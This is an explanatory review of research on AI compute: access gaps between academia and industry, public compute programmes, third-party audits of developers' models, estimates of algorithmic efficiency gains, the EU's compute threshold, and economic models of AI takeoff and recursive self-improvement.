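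About 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little compute, and academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their needs had outgrown their access. Heavy users worried most about the future, especially those in academia. Gelles and colleagues accepted that a lack of compute was holding back work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, but thought this affected only a small minority of AI researchers.

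That minority matters most to the argument about scrutiny because it includes the people best placed to examine the largest models. The survey is stronger evidence against compute subsidies as a way to help AI researchers in general. Gelles and colleagues warned that heavy users would be the most eager to take up new computing resources, so a broad subsidy could widen the gaps among academics.

### The four recommendations in 2026

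Besiroglu and colleagues recommended public computing infrastructure, support for open science, structured access to companies' models and third-party audits.

They wanted governments to give priority in public computing to research that companies were likely to neglect, such as interpretability and safety, or models for neglected tropical diseases and under-resourced languages. The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a two-year pilot in January 2024. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads it, says the pilot gave researchers access to computing, data and models from 12 federal agencies and, eventually, 27 outside partners. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but GovExec (2026), a news site covering the federal government, reported in September that it was becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. Bruch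 (2026) announced for the San Diego Supercomputer Center that NSF had awarded the centre $35 million over five years to run an operations centre for NAIRR. In August, NSF also launched a $100 million programme of state and regional AI infrastructure hubs.

These sums are much smaller than the $2.25 billion in the NAIRR proposals that Gelles and colleagues discussed. But they are only part of the programme's budget, since agencies and companies also contribute resources.

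Britain has spent more on its own machines. The first stage of its AI Research Resource cost £250 million and centred on two supercomputers, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol (Salmon 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). In 2025 the government pledged more than £1 billion to expand the programme, with a target of 20 times its 2025 capacity by 2030. Companies and public bodies can also use the machines, so not all the new capacity will narrow the compute divide. The government has published a first evaluation of the programme's set-up and early operation.

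The authors wanted more sharing of pre-trained models, especially for projects with public benefits and little commercial appeal. *The Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem*, a position paper for ICML 2026, proposed benchmarks for projects with little compute and standard reporting of compute and energy use. It also argued that cheaper hardware and occasional cloud credits would not solve the problem on their own.

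Under **structured access**, a developer lets approved researchers work with a model under controlled conditions without giving them a copy. OpenAI had done this with GPT-3. Besiroglu and colleagues wanted standard rules for such programmes, so that access would be fair and companies could protect their intellectual property, and suggested that NAIRR could set them. NAIRR's new operations centre, a permanent organisation, could take on the task. According to NSF, the centre will run a national portal and bring together models, computing and data.

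Besiroglu and his coauthors proposed a task force to work out how to conduct and pay for third-party audits. By late 2026, two leading developers had made their own arrangements. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

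METR used this access to conclude that an Anthropic risk report from August had understated how much the company's AI progress was accelerating. Outsiders could hardly have reached that judgment from public information. But when METR published its own estimate of the acceleration in November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to take part of the assessment on trust. Besiroglu and colleagues had hoped that audits would also let academics examine industry's models, but none of the four organisations is a university, and these agreements do not yet give academics that access on any significant scale.

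## Use in AI forecasting and compute regulation, 2023 to 2026

Forecasters and regulators need to know how much computing power a given level of AI performance will require in a few years. In 2024, Besiroglu, Thompson and colleagues from both their groups estimated that this requirement halves about every eight months for language models. Other researchers have since reused the estimate, and FutureTech has revised it.

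### Separating better methods from more compute

Language models improved after 2012 because developers trained larger networks on more text, and because they found better methods. To separate the two causes, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for about 230 models on three standard collections of text. They measured each model's loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts the next word, and started from a known scaling law:

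loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. To make each parameter and word count for more over time, the researchers then replaced N with N × e^(pt) and D with D × e^(qt), where t is time in years. Comparing models of different sizes from the same period shows the effect of scale, while comparing models of similar size from different years shows the effect of better methods.

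Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is model size and D is the amount of training text. If better methods raise the effective values of N and D at yearly rates p and q, effective compute grows at the rate p + q. The published coefficients imply a p of about 0.06 and a q of about 0.90, so the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every ln 2 / 0.96 = 0.72 years, or just under nine months. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on resampled data, the median halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Neither p nor q was statistically significant alone, so the data support an overall rate but cannot show whether the savings came from smaller models or from less text. Some of the gain may also come from better text, which the method counts as algorithmic progress.

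The approach came from an earlier study of image classifiers, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), which found that compute requirements on ImageNet halved every nine months, with an interval from 4 to 25 months. In Thompson's earlier ImageNet regression, three years of progress equalled a tenfold increase in compute, which implies a halving time of about 11 months.

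Ho and colleagues also extrapolated from 2014 to 2023 and estimated that better methods had the same effect as up to 22,000 times more compute, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. In a second calculation, they found that scale accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance, averaging each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added.

The 22,000 figure is much less certain than the halving time. It is based on an average over ten versions of the model, and small differences in halving time compound over nine years. A halving time of exactly 8.4 months, for example, gives only about 7,400. Ho and colleagues pointed out that no comparison in their data showed a gain of even 10,000. They also warned that some methods might help only at large scale.

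### FutureTech's revision

A FutureTech team that included Thompson tested that warning in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025). The team trained small language models with and without particular improvements and measured the compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the individual savings gave a predicted gain of 21.7-fold over the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. The actual gain was 7.9-fold, because the improvements partly overlapped.

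The transformer behaved differently. Its advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from about eightfold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the two curves to the budgets of notable models in 2023, about 10²² FLOP, and built up a total:

| Source of the gain | Saving in compute at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold |
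| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| All combined | about 3,360-fold |

The first two depend on scale, and together they account for 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically. The combined gain is 2.1-fold a year, compared with the 2.8-fold implied by an eight-month halving time. This lengthens the halving time to about 11 months, which is well inside the original interval, so the average rate has changed less than the explanation for it. Much of the apparently steady progress may have come from applying two discoveries with increasing amounts of compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold.

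The measured rate also depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of transformers that activate only part of the network for each word, trained with growing budgets. Their efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at about twice that of an ordinary transformer.

The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so applying the results to much larger models requires a long extrapolation. The 352-fold figure is sensitive to small errors in the slope of the LSTM curve, which few researchers have studied. The team did not test data quality or any methods introduced after 2023. The evidence that gains depend on scale is good, but the exact share attributed to each method is provisional.

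### What this means for a fixed threshold

Compute governance is policy that grants or restricts access to computing power, or sets regulatory thresholds based on it. The best-known threshold is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

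If requirements halve every eight months, they halve 4.5 times in three years. A result that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would then need

10²⁵ / 2^4.5 = 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP

and a developer could repeat it at less than a twentieth of the threshold. A model just under the line in three years could match one that takes 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP now. The uncertainty in the rate makes a large difference:

| Basis | Halving time | Compute needed after three years |
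|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, fast end of the interval | 4.5 months | 3.9 × 10²² FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues, rounded central estimate | 8 months | 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 11.2 months | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end of the interval | 14.3 months | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Even these rates may not apply to a developer who stays below the threshold. If gains come mostly from applying scale-dependent methods with growing amounts of compute, a developer whose compute is fixed will miss many of them. On the other hand, the estimates cover only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leave out later training and the extra computation that reasoning models use to work through a problem before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in initial training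 compute. At the eight-month rate, that equals more than two years of progress.

Defenders of thresholds, including Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), reply that a threshold only has to identify which models deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. Outsiders can check the figure, and because large training runs are expensive, most small companies and university groups fall below the threshold. Other evidence, such as tests of dangerous capabilities, can then determine what the developer must do.

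The AI Act partly follows this design. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below it as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold, and the Act lists algorithmic improvements as a reason for doing so. The estimates therefore strongly support revising the threshold regularly and using tests that can catch models below it, but they give less reason to abandon compute as a first filter, since the alternatives are harder to measure in advance.

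There is no documented link between the language-model paper and the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, which negotiators agreed on in December 2023, three months before the paper appeared. Heim had written the 2022 compute trends paper with Besiroglu and others, but this does not show that their findings influenced the law.

### From faster research to takeoff models

Forecasters have used feedback loops like the growth paper's to model AI takeoff, the transition from AI that has large economic effects to AI that can do all cognitive work.

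Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson guessed that the second kind of AI would need 10,000 times more "effective compute", though anything from ten to 100 million times seemed plausible. Effective compute is the product of three quantities:

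effective compute = quality of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

With human researchers alone, a simple calculation gave eight years and a more careful one gave 12. When AI could also speed up research and raise the output that pays for chips, the estimate fell to five years. Ten thousand simulations with varied assumptions gave a median of about three years. A tenth of them gave less than 0.8 years, and a tenth gave more than 12.5.

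Davidson's model belongs to the same semi-endogenous family as the growth paper, but it is more pessimistic about substitution. If AI takes over half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. Even unlimited AI labour on the automated half raises output by only another factor of four, because the remaining human tasks limit total output. This implies an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67, whereas the growth paper used one. The model still produces fast growth because AI keeps taking over more tasks. In software research, Davidson gave computing power for experiments the role that machines play elsewhere, and noted that a shortage of it could slow progress.

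*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* acknowledges Davidson's comments, and Davidson acknowledges Besiroglu's feedback. According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch also coded Davidson's model and ran the simulations. None of this shows that Davidson adopted the growth paper's estimates. He made the deliberately cautious assumption that algorithms for training highly capable AI doubled in efficiency every 2.5 years, far slower than the later estimate of every eight months.

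*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) extended the argument by examining whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster. AI that can do most human jobs removes the limit that population sets in the growth paper, because an economy can build more workers the way it builds machines. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow automation. They found explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but did not think the evidence justified high confidence.

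Besiroglu and others at Epoch later built a full model of this process, *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), which combines hardware and software research with investment and the gradual automation of work. They put it online so that users could change its assumptions. Gundlach and colleagues list *GATE* among the forecasts that assume smooth efficiency gains regardless of scale. If these gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, a chip shortage would slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth of training runs.

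### Would scarce compute stop AI from improving itself?

The sharpest version of this dispute concerns a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without any additional hardware. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle it with data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* In the growth paper's notation, their equation for progress in algorithms is

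Ȧ = B × A^θ × F(compute, labour)^λ

where F is research effort and λ allows for wasted effort when many researchers work in parallel. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so labour grows with A. If the elasticity of substitution is above one, labour can make up for fixed compute, and progress explodes when θ + λ is above one. If it is below one, fixed compute puts a ceiling on F, and an explosion requires θ alone to be above one. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion already.

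Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to salaries, these companies used much more of it per employee. The estimate was 2.58, which implies that one can easily replace the other. But researchers may need to test ideas on models close in size to the best ones, which kept growing. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

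The data do not show which of the two versions is correct. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used one third as much compute for research as for training in every year, which makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The growth paper's elasticity of about one came from much smaller vision projects, so it does not resolve the question for today's leading companies either.

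Both authors later joined a larger team that studied whether AI progress has already become self-sustaining. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call the earlier substitution result inconclusive and ask whether progress would keep accelerating if human labour and training compute stopped growing. It would if the product of three numbers exceeds one: the return on research effort, the extra research effort gained from more capable AI, and the extra capability gained from better algorithms.

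The clearest documented use of the 2024 paper in forecasting is by Cunningham and colleagues, who take from Ho and colleagues the estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year, so the first number is one. They put the third at 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index must make research more than about 15% more productive. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, after a rise of about 16 points. That is about 9% a point, below the required 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high.

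Their conclusion that progress is not yet self-sustaining depends heavily on the borrowed estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. Replacing only the tripling with Gundlach and colleagues' 2.1-fold rate raises the threshold from 15% to about 23%. Replacing it with a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year, which Cunningham and colleagues list for all stages of training together, lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the reported 9% would then be enough. (These substitutions are not in their paper.) An error in this rate alone can therefore reverse the conclusion, and the argument about compute is also unsettled.

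*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu on the experimental compute bottleneck but leaves that bottleneck out of its own model, so it cannot show when a shortage of chips would prevent an intelligence explosion.

### Broad automation, Mechanize and the evidence so far

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that AI that could do ordinary jobs would create far more value than AI that could only do research. They reasoned that research makes up a small part of the economy and that much productivity growth comes from giving workers more capital. They also expected that AI able to automate research fully would already be able to do most other work.

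The growth paper's model suggests a partial reply to Erdil and Barnett. In its steady state, capital per worker keeps growing only because technology does, so counting capital and research as separate sources of growth understates research's long-run contribution. Their case is stronger over the next decade or two, when using existing methods in more jobs could raise output long before new discoveries do.

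That year, the two of them and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces and tasks for training AI to do people's jobs. Besiroglu moved from measuring automation to trying to bring it about, and the founders now have a financial interest in broad automation. Thompson stayed at FutureTech.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI can speed up parts of research before it has transformed the wider economy. In *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), which Anthropic published and Cunningham and colleagues cite, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code are a crude measure of research, but METR also concluded that AI progress at Anthropic was accelerating. This is the kind of AI-augmented research described in the growth paper, though in a field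 that already has abundant compute and quick, automatic tests. The evidence does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, since leading AI companies have also been adding staff and chips. It also does not refute Erdil and Barnett's claim about value, because faster AI research need not mean equally large gains in ordinary work.

The growth paper's forecast concerns total factor productivity, the part of output growth that additional capital and labour do not explain. Nobody has yet shown that AI has changed it in the United States. Output per hour cannot show this, because it also rises when workers get more equipment, including AI hardware. Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence of how better AI affects total output, and describe AI's measured contribution to GDP as small relative to its capabilities. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in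 ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years, though on average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. This evidence does not yet test the forecast, which assumes that deep learning has already spread through all of research.
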